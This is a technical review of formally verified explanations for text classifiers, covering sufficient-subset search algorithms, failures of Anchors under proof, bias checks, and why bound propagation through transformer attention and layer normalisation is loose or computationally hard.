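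If every word costs 1, the answer is a smallest sufficient subset. Other costs let the user express a preference. In the toy review "great plot superb acting", {great} and {superb} both suffice, and a user who raises the cost of "superb" to 3 will get {great}. The answer is also minimal whatever the costs are, because removing a word always lowers the total cost, so if the remaining words still sufficed, they would have been the answer instead. A solution always exists, since the whole text is sufficient.

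La Malfa and colleagues mostly give all words the same cost, which favors short explanations. They prefer short explanations because these apply to more texts. Any text that contains all the words of a longer explanation also contains those of a shorter one inside it.

### Hitting sets and sparse attacks

One of the two algorithms adapts the search that Ignatiev and colleagues used to find the smallest explanations for tabular data. It keeps a list of word sets, each containing the words that one counterexample changed.

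1. Choose the cheapest set of words that shares at least one word with every set on the list. At the start the list is empty, so this is the empty set.
2. Call the verifier to check whether fixing the chosen words guarantees the prediction.
3. If it does, return them. If not, add the words that the counterexample changed to the list and go back to step 1.

On the toy review, the verifier first tests the empty set and finds a counterexample that changes "great" and "superb". The next candidate, {great}, contains one of those words, and the verifier's second call confirms that {great} is sufficient.

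The first candidate that suffices is optimal. Every sufficient subset must contain a word from each set on the list, because otherwise the counterexample behind that set would still be possible. The candidate in step 1 therefore never has a higher cost than the best sufficient subset.

The speed of this search depends on how many words each counterexample changes. Suppose the verifier's first counterexample had changed all four words, although two changes were enough. The set {plot} would then hit everything on the list. It would fail the check, perhaps with a counterexample that changes the other three words, and {acting} could be the next candidate. That would fail too, and the search would then be left with "great" and "superb". The search would need four verifier calls for a four-word text, and it would waste far more calls on a real review.

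La Malfa and colleagues found that the plain version often didn't finish on text, especially with a large ε or many neighbouring words, so they added a routine that searches for sparse adversarial attacks, which are counterexamples that change as few words as possible. The routine picks a few free words at random and shifts their embeddings, within the allowed region, in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the class changes, it tries again with fewer words, until it finds no more attacks or uses up its budget. Any attack it finds is a valid counterexample, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The search needs only ordinary runs of the network, which are much faster than verifier calls.

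### Searching for the words to free

The other algorithm looks for the set of words with the highest total weight that can all vary at once without changing the class. The remaining words are the explanation. La Malfa and colleagues took this algorithm from work by Isil Dillig and colleagues (2012) on a related problem in logic.

The method is a branch-and-bound search that starts with every word fixed. It picks a word and uses the verifier to check whether that word can vary along with the words already free. If so, the search splits into two branches, one with the word free and one with it fixed. In the branch where the word is free, it also discards every remaining word that can't join the free ones. Those words couldn't join later either, because freeing more words only gives the class more ways to change. The search abandons a branch when even freeing every word still available there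 couldn't beat the best free set so far.

On the toy review, the search can free "great" first, which gives a worst total of 1. It can't also free "superb", since the worst total would fall to −2, but it can free "plot" and "acting". The free set then has three words, and {superb} is the explanation. The branch that keeps "great" fixed has only three words left to free, so it can't do better and the search skips it.

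The deletion algorithm for images also frees features one at a time, but it never backtracks to try keeping a feature it has freed. Branch and bound does, so it finds a smallest subset rather than just a minimal one. In the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Once either algorithm has found the lowest cost, the verifier can check every other set of words with the same cost. On the toy review, this would show that {great} and {superb} are the only smallest explanations. The full list may be more useful to a reader than a single explanation, because it shows which words have substitutes elsewhere in the text.

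### The networks and the run times

The networks were either convolutional or fully connected, meaning that each unit took input from every unit in the previous layer. They had three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters. Each network took a fixed number of words, between 10 and 100, and represented each word by only five numbers. The texts were tweets, single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and film reviews (the IMDB dataset). La Malfa and colleagues cut longer texts to fit, so the networks used at most 100 words of the longest IMDB review, which has 2,315. Accuracy on test data ranged from 69% to 89%.

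They chose 40 texts from each data set to explain, half of them positive and half negative. They deliberately included strongly worded texts and ones that often fool a classifier, such as those with double negations, so the averages don't describe a random sample. They used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones. Neurify, which carries symbolic bounds through the network, was more efficient on those.

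The paper's supplement lists search times for five short texts, with a ball around each embedding and a two-hour limit. La Malfa and colleagues chose these cases to show the benefit of the sparse attacks.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets: seconds | With sparse attacks: seconds | Branch and bound: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
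| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 79 | 0.8 |
| A tweet about a day spent on chores | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 1,521 | 0.4 |
| A tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 159 | 931 |

With the attacks, three searches that had run out of time now finish. Branch and bound takes under a second on three of the texts, but on the last one it is nearly six times slower than hitting sets with attacks. Nothing obvious about the texts predicts which algorithm will be faster.

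Explanations take much longer to compute when the ball is larger. La Malfa and colleagues report 8 ± 8 seconds for branch and bound and 64 ± 64 seconds for hitting sets at ε = 0.01, compared with 2,540 ± 2,539 and 3,563 ± 3,536 seconds at ε = 0.1. These look like the midpoints of ranges. If so, branch and bound took from about a second to 85 minutes at the larger radius, and hitting sets took from half a minute to just under the two-hour limit. Explanations also grew from 5 ± 5 words to 7.5 ± 2.5. For some texts, the verifier timed out at certain values of ε and the search produced no explanation.

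This is one reason most of the paper's results use boxes around neighbouring words, which were quicker to verify. The largest network that could be explained took 100 words as input, and each free word could move within a box around its 25 nearest neighbours.

La Malfa and colleagues judged the explanations by reading them. Most were short and fitted the predicted sentiment, and more accurate networks tended to give more sensible ones. Explanations for weaker networks sometimes contained words such as "film" and "and". The researchers see this as a flaw in the classifier, and they may be right. But "film" could also be in an explanation because of a point in the box around it that isn't a word, and the experiments don't separate the two causes.

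### Anchors with high precision that fail the proof

The paper's most striking result concerns Anchors, the sampling method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced. They also call each set of words that it returns an Anchor, and define the precision of a set S as

precision(S) = the probability that f(x) = f(v), for x drawn at random from texts that keep the words in S.

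The program can only estimate a set's precision. It starts with the empty set and adds words one at a time, drawing more samples for the candidates that are hardest to rank. It accepts a set once the samples show, with about 95% confidence, that the precision is above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the accepted sets, it picks the one that applies to the most texts. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the Anchor is {not, bad}.

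La Malfa and colleagues computed Anchors for their texts, using a language model to supply the random replacements. They then used a verifier to check whether each Anchor was a sufficient subset when the other words could move anywhere in the box around their k nearest neighbours.

| Network and texts | k | Average precision | Anchors proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
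| Fully connected, tweets | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If the test included all 40 texts, 12.5% is five Anchors and 7.5% is three. La Malfa and colleagues call the Anchors for convolutional networks even more brittle, but those Anchors were also tested against larger boxes, so the comparison isn't fair.

An explanation can have high precision and still fail a proof of sufficiency, because precision is an average while sufficiency must hold for every allowed change. Suppose the class changes only if three particular words each take one specific value out of 16 equally likely ones. This happens in one random text out of 4,096, so the precision is 0.9998. A thousand samples would probably miss every such text, but a complete verifier would find one. A sufficient subset, however, always has a precision of exactly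 1 under any distribution that stays within the allowed changes.

The two tests also cover different inputs. La Malfa and colleagues expected precise Anchors to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts a language model can generate. That expectation seems too strong, because even a small box can contain points that change the prediction but that sampling never reaches, including vectors that aren't words.

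Earlier work on tabular data suggests that such vectors are not the only reason Anchors fail. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked Anchors for boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. In one example, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the Anchor was no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four are also true of the toad in the same data set, which the model classified as an amphibian. On four of five larger data sets, between 80% and 99.7% of the Anchors failed the check. On the fifth, which concerned loans, only 3% did. These models use no embeddings, so every counterexample is a combination of ordinary feature values, though many of these combinations may never occur in practice.

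A similar pattern appears for images. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that Anchors were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs, even though no pixel could change by more than 1%.

Anchors are a poor basis for claiming that the other words cannot matter, but La Malfa and colleagues note that they were not designed to give such a guarantee. Their purpose is to help people predict what a model will usually do, and they serve it well. In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues showed participants one explanation of a system that answers questions about an image, and asked them to predict its other answers where they felt confident. With an Anchor, 93% of the predictions were right for one image and 99% for another, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME.

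### Forcing words in

La Malfa and colleagues can also repair an Anchor by requiring the explanation to include all of its words, then searching for the set of added words that minimizes their objective. This constraint never makes the problem unsolvable, because adding words to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient.

They applied this to the sentence "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", which a convolutional network had classified correctly. The sentence's Anchor failed the proof, and the search found the smallest set of words to add to the Anchor so that it passed.

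The repair adds as few words as possible, but the resulting explanation may not be minimal. If sampling had produced the Anchor {plot} for the toy review, the repair would give {plot, great}, in which "plot" is unnecessary. The repair that Ignatiev and colleagues used for boosted trees does give a minimal explanation, though it may differ from the Anchor more than it has to. It runs the deletion algorithm and tests the Anchor's features last, so they tend to be kept, but it drops any that are unnecessary. For the pit viper, it returned six features, including only two of the Anchor's four.

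### Forcing words out, and a test for bias

An exclude constraint forbids certain words in the explanation. To apply it, the user gives each forbidden word a greater weight than all the permitted words combined. If the sufficient subset with the lowest total weight still contains a forbidden word, then every sufficient subset does.

This gives a test for biased decisions. A decision is biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name, can change the class. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient subset contains at least one protected word.

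To prove this, first suppose that some sufficient subset contains no protected words. The prediction then holds however the protected words change, so changing them alone can't alter the class, and the decision is not biased. Conversely, suppose that the decision is not biased. Then fixing all the other words guarantees the prediction, so they form a sufficient subset with no protected words.

One verifier call is therefore enough to detect this kind of bias. The verifier lets the protected words vary, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the class can change. The full search is useful only to show how the protected words combine with others in an explanation.

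In one example, a fully connected network that takes ten words as input was given "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". With ε = 0.05, every sufficient subset contained "Derrida", and the explanation the search returned contained seven of the ten words. In another example, the input was "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida", and every sufficient subset contained a proper name.

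These examples are weaker than they first appear. The second review later calls the film "masterful", but the network receives only the first ten words. Half of them are names, and none of the ten gives a clear verdict, so the names may well determine the class. For this review, each free word could also move anywhere in a box around its 375 nearest neighbours. In an embedding trained on sentiment, the neighbours of "Salma" need not be names, so the proof doesn't establish that the class would change if another actress had starred in the film.

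The definition also misses some cases. Suppose a director's name replaced "superb" in the toy review and had the same scores. The set {great} would still be sufficient, so the decision would count as unbiased, even though the name contributes as much to the total as "great" does. In logic-based explanation terms, the name would be relevant but not necessary.

La Malfa and colleagues also used the method to examine errors. A fully connected network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation included "not". They conclude that the network can't recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation and treats "not" as a sign of a negative review. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how the network combines the two words. It shows only that the guarantee would fail if "not" were allowed to change while the other words in the smallest sufficient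 subset stayed fixed. Running the network on sentences with "not" but without "dreadful" would test their reading more directly.

### Limits, and the work that followed

None of the networks was a transformer, and other choices also made verification easier. Each word was represented by five numbers, so a 50-word text gave the network 250 input numbers, compared with 25,000 for an embedding of 500 numbers per word. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings for the sentiment task itself, which had only two classes. The definition applies to any number of classes, but each check has to rule out every class other than the predicted one, and with two classes there is only one to rule out. They leave richer embeddings and tasks with more classes to future research.

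Much of the later work that used their definition returned to images. The verifier covers a continuous box around a discrete set of neighbouring words, although Wu and colleagues, who developed VeriX, describe the box as in effect a finite set of tokens, and so "intrinsically discrete". Later papers also use the term "optimal robust explanation" in a weaker sense. De Palma and colleagues apply it to the explanations that the deletion algorithm finds with a complete verifier. These are minimal but not always the smallest possible. They write that even these explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units or inputs with more than a few dimensions.

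*Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one experiment on language. Its method merges similar units to get a smaller network whose output range always contains the original's, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the result for the smaller network is inconclusive, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. On images, it reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

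The language experiment used safeNLP, a benchmark built from the medical queries that Casadio and colleagues had studied. Computing an explanation took 0.66 seconds per query instead of 0.71, and the explanations had 6.67 features on average. These features are numbers in a vector that a separate language model computes from the whole query. The explanation lists which of those numbers must stay fixed, so it doesn't show which words of the query mattered. The paper also says that small changes to the vector preserve the meaning of the sentence, although Casadio and colleagues had found that a region around a query can include sentences with different meanings.

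The same benchmark is part of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It has two small networks, one for each set of queries that Casadio and colleagues used. Each takes its input from Sentence-BERT, a transformer that converts sentences into vectors. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the same class for every point in a box of such vectors. The proof does not cover the transformer.

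## Why is a transformer harder to verify than an image network?

A search for a sufficient subset calls the verifier many times, each time to check whether the margin stays positive on every allowed input when some words are fixed and the others are free. La Malfa and colleagues could check this for small convolutional and fully connected networks. In a transformer, the verifier must also compute bounds through attention and layer normalisation, where they loosen much faster than in the ReLU layers of an ordinary image network.

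If the verifier's lower bound on the margin is negative, we can't tell whether the class can change or the bound is too loose to show that it can't.

### How bounds pass through a ReLU layer

Bound propagation encloses each non-linear step of the network between straight lines. Suppose the input x to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The output never rises above the line 0.75(x + 1), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range, and never falls below the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The two lines enclose an area of 6 when α = 0 and 2 when α = 1, so α = 1 is the sensible choice. If the range doesn't contain zero, the ReLU is on or off throughout and the enclosure is exact.

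Lines work better than plain intervals because they preserve how two numbers depend on the same variable. If two units both output x, intervals put their difference anywhere between −4 and 4, while the lines cancel and give exactly 0. The verifier substitutes the lines into one another, layer by layer, until it has bounded the margin by a linear function of the input, whose lowest value over a box or a ball is easy to compute.

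### Queries multiply keys

An attention score is a sum of products, each a number from the query times a number from the key. If the word at the query's position is fixed, its query in the first layer is constant, so the score is linear in the key and easy to handle in verification. But from the second layer on, every position contains information from the free words, so both factors vary in every product.

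Take one such product, with q between 1 and 3 and k between 0 and 2. Its graph is a saddle, and a verifier has to find a flat plane that lies above it. Two planes are natural choices:

2q + k − 2 and 3k.

Each plane is exact along two edges of the rectangle but too high by 4 at one corner. At q = 3, k = 0 the product is 0, but the first plane gives 4. At q = 1, k = 2 the product is 2, but the second plane gives 6. This error is the width of q's range times the width of k's range, so doubling both ranges quadruples it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, adds up 64 such products for every score. A verifier that encloses each product separately therefore adds up 64 errors.

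### Softmax couples the words

Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the weights of all the other words. Suppose one position attends to "great", "plot" and "acting". The margin would be 5 if it attended only to "great", −2 if only to "plot", and −4 if only to "acting". The actual margin is the average of these three values, weighted by attention. The verifier has only an interval for each score, and the exponentials of the scores lie in [4, 8] for "great" and in [1, 3] for each of the other two.

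The simplest method bounds each weight separately. The weight of "great" is at least 4/(4 + 3 + 3) = 0.4, and the weights of "plot" and "acting" are each at most 3/(3 + 4 + 1) = 0.375. The margin is then at least

0.4 × 5 − 0.375 × 2 − 0.375 × 4 = −0.25,

so the proof fails. But these three weights add up to 1.15, which no softmax can produce. In the true worst case "great" has its lowest score and the others have their highest, the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.2. The prediction holds, and the verifier missed it only because it treated the weights as independent.

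### Layer normalisation divides

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the numbers in a vector and divides by their standard deviation. To bound the standard deviation, a verifier has to bound a sum of squares with one term for each number. Suppose the allowed changes can move the vector by a distance of at most 1. Any single number could change by nearly 1, but they cannot all do so at once, because the squares of the changes add up to at most 1. A verifier that bounds each square separately allows every number its largest change at once. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates that for the 768-number vectors of GPT-2 small, this overstates the squared part of the change in variance by a factor of 767.

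These errors compound from layer to layer. Loose bounds on the first layer's output become wide input ranges for the second layer's multiplications, where the error grows with the product of the widths of those ranges.

### The first transformer verifiers

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published one of the first verifiers for transformers. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), the verifier always encloses a product using the first of the two choices of plane above. It breaks softmax down into exponentials, a reciprocal and further products, and encloses each in turn. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues replaced the planes with a kind of zonotope designed for transformers, which made the proofs faster and more precise.

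Both methods are sound but incomplete. Another group obtained exact answers for transformers that use sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, but their method scales less well. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) reports knowing of only a few works on verifying transformers and says that general positive results on what can be decided about them "have yet to be explored".

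### An exact answer for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves the interval problem from the example exactly. When all scores but one are fixed, the weighted average has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where y is the exponential of the remaining score, c is that word's contribution, and A and D are constants. As y grows, this expression always rises, always falls, or stays constant. Because this is true for each score, the minimum is always reached at a corner of the box, where every score is at one end of its interval.

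A box for K words has 2ᴷ corners, but only K + 1 of them need checking. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's contribution. At the minimum, words that contribute less than the average should therefore have their highest scores, and words that contribute more should have their lowest. So the method sorts the words by contribution and tries every cut-off point. In the example there are four candidates:

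| Words at their highest score | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.33 |
| "acting" | 0.75 |
| "acting", "plot" | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.57 |

For 49 words, the method checks 50 candidates instead of about 560 trillion. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method that uses only the contributions and the score intervals can do better.

They built this step into CROWN, a widely used program for linear bound propagation, and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. These networks cut an image of a handwritten digit into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The table shows the share of correctly classified digits for which each verifier proved that the class never changes.

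| Task | Tokens | Change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 2% | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 3% | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 5% | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 2% | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 3% | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 2% | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large, but accuracy of wording matters here too: the drop from two classes to ten is also large, where the proof has to rule out nine other classes instead of one. Attention makes CROWN's own bounds worsen quickly as the allowed changes grow. On the 16-token networks for two digits, its average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 for changes of 2%, −8.3 for 3% and −74.5 for 5%.

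On synthetic attention problems, the share of cases the verifier could prove fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew. Even with the exact softmax step, it was 18% with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and zero with 32 or more. The verifier accounts for only part of this drop. The reported figures imply that the average margin under the strongest attack also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, so many of the unproved cases may be ones where the output really can change. Among the trained digit classifiers, however, the networks with 49 tokens did better than those with 16. Verification can apparently still succeed on long inputs if training has left the network with a large enough margin.

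More computing time did not fix this either. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also ran a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the set of inputs into ever smaller parts and bounds each one separately. They gave it ten minutes per problem on attention blocks with only four tokens. On one set of 24 problems, it proved 12 and left the rest unsettled, while the exact softmax step proved 15 of them in a fraction of a second each.

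The exact step can't recover information already lost in the intervals. The scores of "plot" and "acting" depend on the same query, so it may be impossible for both to be at their highest at once, even though the box allows it. Each replacement for "great" also has its own score and contribution, but the box allows the highest score of one replacement to be combined with the lowest contribution of another.

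### Choosing between two planes

Liu and colleagues improve a different step, the product of query and key. Of the two planes in the earlier example, neither is always better, and the lower of the two at each point would be a tighter bound than either. That combination has a crease in it, though, and a verifier that carried every crease forward would face exponentially many cases. Their idea is to write the lower of two numbers a and b as

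min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Verifiers already replace a ReLU with a line of slope α. Doing so here turns the creased surface into a flat plane, (1 − α) times the first plane plus α times the second. In the example, α = ½ gives q + 2k − 1, which is off by 2 at each of the two bad corners instead of by 4 at one of them. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for the best one.

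They tried two ways of choosing α. A quick rule picks whichever of the two planes has the smaller estimated error. A slower method starts with an initial α for each product in the network and adjusts them all together by gradient descent, as in training, until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive or time runs out.

The tests used ten transformers that classify film reviews (SST) or business reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, with 8 heads per layer and 512 numbers per token. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. Each network was tested on 140 tasks. In each task, one word's embedding could move within a ball while the rest of the sentence stayed fixed, and Liu and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which the proof still succeeded.

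With one layer, the new bounds were about as good as those of Shi's verifier. With six layers, the quick rule proved radii up to 1.8 times as large, and the slower method up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. It makes sense that the benefit grows with depth, since looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next.

| Network | Shi's verifier: seconds | Quick rule: seconds | Gradient descent: seconds |
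|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers, SST | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers, SST | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

These are the best cases, and the typical improvement is probably smaller. In a separate test on the three-layer SST network at a fixed radius, the slower method raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.5%. A better enclosure of softmax, taken from earlier work, raised it by 1.2%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%.

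No choice of α removes the error at the centre of the rectangle. There, q = 2 and k = 1, so the product is 2, but both planes and every mixture of them give 3. No other plane above the product does better, because it must be at least 0 at the corner (1, 0) and at least 6 at the corner (3, 2), and therefore at least 3 halfway between them. Ataei proves a general version of this. When a verifier encloses one operation at a time, the curved parts of its errors add up as if every operation could reach its worst case at once. For a single layer of operations, no choice of slopes avoids this.

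The networks with 512 numbers per token were also easier to verify than standard ones in one respect, because their version of layer normalisation doesn't compute the variance and so involves no division. The guarantee also covers only a ball around an embedding, and Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with regions drawn around real words.

### What makes a single head hard

Rezazadeh and Davoodi open their paper by naming softmax attention as the reason transformers are hard to verify. Ataei studies a single attention head and instead attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key. The exact softmax step supports Ataei's view, because once the score intervals are known, finding the worst case takes little more than a sort. The hard part is working out which scores the inputs can produce.

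Ataei's proof uses a head with only two tokens, one of which supplies the query. Each token can move anywhere in a box, and the contributions are fixed, so the output depends only on the score between the two tokens. The score is largest when every coordinate is at one end of its range, and finding the best combination of ends is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast (polynomial-time) method for it.

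Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always estimate the true worst case to within half a percent of the output's range, even for heads whose score varies by no more than 2.

The situation is different for lists of substitutes. Suppose each of the three words in the earlier example has one listed substitute, and the word at the attending position stays fixed.

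| Word | Exponential of score | Contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| fine | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| plot | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| storyline | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| acting | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| performances | 3 | −4 | −12 |

The margin is the sum of three products divided by the sum of three exponentials. The divisor is always positive, so the margin is positive exactly when the sum of the products is. We can find the lowest possible sum by taking the lowest product at each position separately, which gives 16 − 3 − 12 = 1. The class therefore stays the same for all eight versions of the text. A verifier that used only the intervals would combine the exponential of "great" with the contribution of "fine", and the exponential of "storyline" with the contribution of "plot". It would get (4 × 2 − 3 × 2 − 3 × 4)/10 = −1 and fail to prove this.

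To find the exact worst margin, not just its sign, the method subtracts a trial value from every contribution, checks the sign again and narrows the trial value. If the attending word can change too, the method repeats the calculation for each substitute. The earlier example has 20 free positions with 16 options each, which makes 16²⁰ texts, but the calculation needs only about 16 × 320 = 5,120 scores.

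The choice of allowed changes affects how hard verification is. For a single attention head, the problem can be solved exactly and quickly when the allowed words are listed, but the usual step of drawing a box around their embeddings makes it NP-hard in general.

### Why a result for one head does not cover a network

The fast solution depends on each position having a short list of possible vectors, which is true only at the input to the first layer. After one layer of attention, the vector at each position depends on all the words. With 16²⁰ possible texts, a position can hold up to 16²⁰ different vectors, so the verifier has to enclose them in a continuous shape. From the second layer on, it has to solve the hard version of the problem.

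Even within the first layer, different heads can have different worst-case texts. One head's might have "fine" in the first position while another's has "great". Adding up their separate worst cases gives a sound bound, but perhaps no text attains it. The small network and the layer normalisation that come after attention loosen the bound further.

For the cases without an exact solution, Ataei constructs a bound that treats the scores and the contributions together. It adds variables for the products of attention weights and token changes and constrains all of them jointly, so the bound can't freely combine the highest score of one input with the lowest contribution of another. The bound's error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. Ataei proves that the error can't shrink faster than this in general.

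Ataei tested the bound on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token vector that a head reads, including the one that supplies the query, could vary within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The bound was tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its accuracy depended on the radius. In the table, the error is the gap between the bound and the worst output a search found, as a share of how far the output can move.

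| Radius, as a share of the vector's length | Median error | Cases with an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% |

These movements are very small, and replacing one word with another would normally move a vector much further. GPT-2's attention is so sensitive that at a radius of 1%, in the median case, at least one attention weight has a certified upper bound about 14 times its lower bound. The calculation is also slow. One head took a median of 22 seconds on 5 tokens, and over six minutes on 13. With the query fixed, the exact method took 0.13 seconds.

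### What worst-case results say about a given model

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whole transformers instead of single heads. They ask whether there is any input that a given transformer encoder (the kind used to classify text) accepts. Searching for a counterexample to a candidate subset is a problem of this type, and they give checking an abductive explanation as one of their examples.

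For idealised transformer encoders, it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts at least one text, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every encoder. These encoders take texts of any length, calculate with unlimited precision and replace softmax with hardmax, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues show that such an encoder can check whether a text describes a correct tiling, an arrangement of coloured tiles in which all neighbours match. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether a correct tiling exists, so the question about encoders is undecidable too. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

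The question is decidable for real models because they calculate with a fixed number of bits. With so few distinct numbers available, an encoder gives the same output for a very long text as for a suitably shortened one, so only texts up to a certain length need checking. That length can be exponential in the size of the encoder. For encoders with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position embeddings, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

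For sufficient subsets, these results are less discouraging than they sound. When the allowed changes only substitute words, the text keeps its length, so a program could in principle try every combination. If length is limited and the limit counts towards the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete. The worse results matter if the allowed changes include inserting any number of words. Sälzer and colleagues also leave open whether their undecidability and hardness results hold for softmax, which real models use.

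NP-completeness alone can't explain why transformers lag behind image networks, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet verifiers have proved useful properties of networks with 100,000 ReLUs. A worst-case result means that every fast method must fail on some networks, but a particular trained model may not be one of them. In Ataei's theory, a head is easy to verify at any radius if one token's score is certain to stay well above all the others. But only 2 of the 6,480 cases from GPT-2 had such a token, and at a radius of 1%, 94% of the cases lay in the range where every method had been loose on synthetic heads. So for GPT-2 at least, the difficulty seems to arise in practice.

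Hardness results also apply only to methods that always give the right answer, or one guaranteed to be close to it. An incomplete verifier avoids them by sometimes giving no answer. Its usefulness in practice depends on how often that happens on the models and sets of changes that people care about, which can only be measured by experiment.

### The sizes of verified text models

The table compares the models in the two 2026 studies of text transformers.

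| Study | Model | What the proof covers | Length of text | Words that may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers, 1 to 6 layers | The predicted class | Single sentences (SST) or reviews (Yelp), lengths not reported | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, 4 layers | The predicted class | As above | 1 |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | The output of one head at a time | 5, 9 or 13 tokens read by the head | All, by at most 2% of a vector's length |

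La Malfa and colleagues used much smaller networks but let many words vary at once. The proofs for whole transformers in the table let only one word vary, as in the first call of the deletion algorithm, when every other word is still fixed. Each word the algorithm frees makes later calls harder, and a short explanation of a 20-word sentence might need a proof with 17 words free.

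## Can sufficient subsets be made affordable for transformer classifiers?

The deletion algorithm makes one verifier call per token. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, so explaining its prediction for an input of that length would take 512 calls. The explanation would take about 43 hours if every call ran for 300 seconds, the limit that Wu and colleagues set for VeriX, and about 26 seconds if every call took 0.05 seconds.

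Both speeds are realistic for small transformers. The proofs by Liu and colleagues took from a fraction of a second to about 16 minutes, but with only one free word and often a single sentence. The number of attention scores in each head grows with the square of the text's length, so 512 tokens require about 655 times as many as 20. We therefore can't infer from these times how long a call would take for a full language model.

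Liu and colleagues' quick rule took about 13 seconds on the six-layer network, so 20 calls for a short sentence would take a little over four minutes. Time may therefore be a smaller obstacle than getting proofs from the later calls, which is much less certain because most of the words are free.

Testing words in blocks can reduce the number of calls. *FAME* describes this approach in VeriX+, a later version of VeriX. VeriX+ tries to free half of the features in one call, and if that fails, it splits the half and tries again. If 8 of 512 tokens have to stay, this takes at most 111 calls. If 256 have to stay, it can take about a thousand, more than the 512 needed to test them one at a time. The first calls also try to free hundreds of tokens at once, and loose bounds are most likely to fail on those calls.

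### Why the smallest subset is harder still

Deletion finds a minimal subset, which may not be a smallest one. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest one for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the guarantee must hold for every allowed change. Σ₂ᴾ is the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

The extra level comes from the form of the question, which is whether

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for every allowed x that agrees with v on S, f(x) = f(v).

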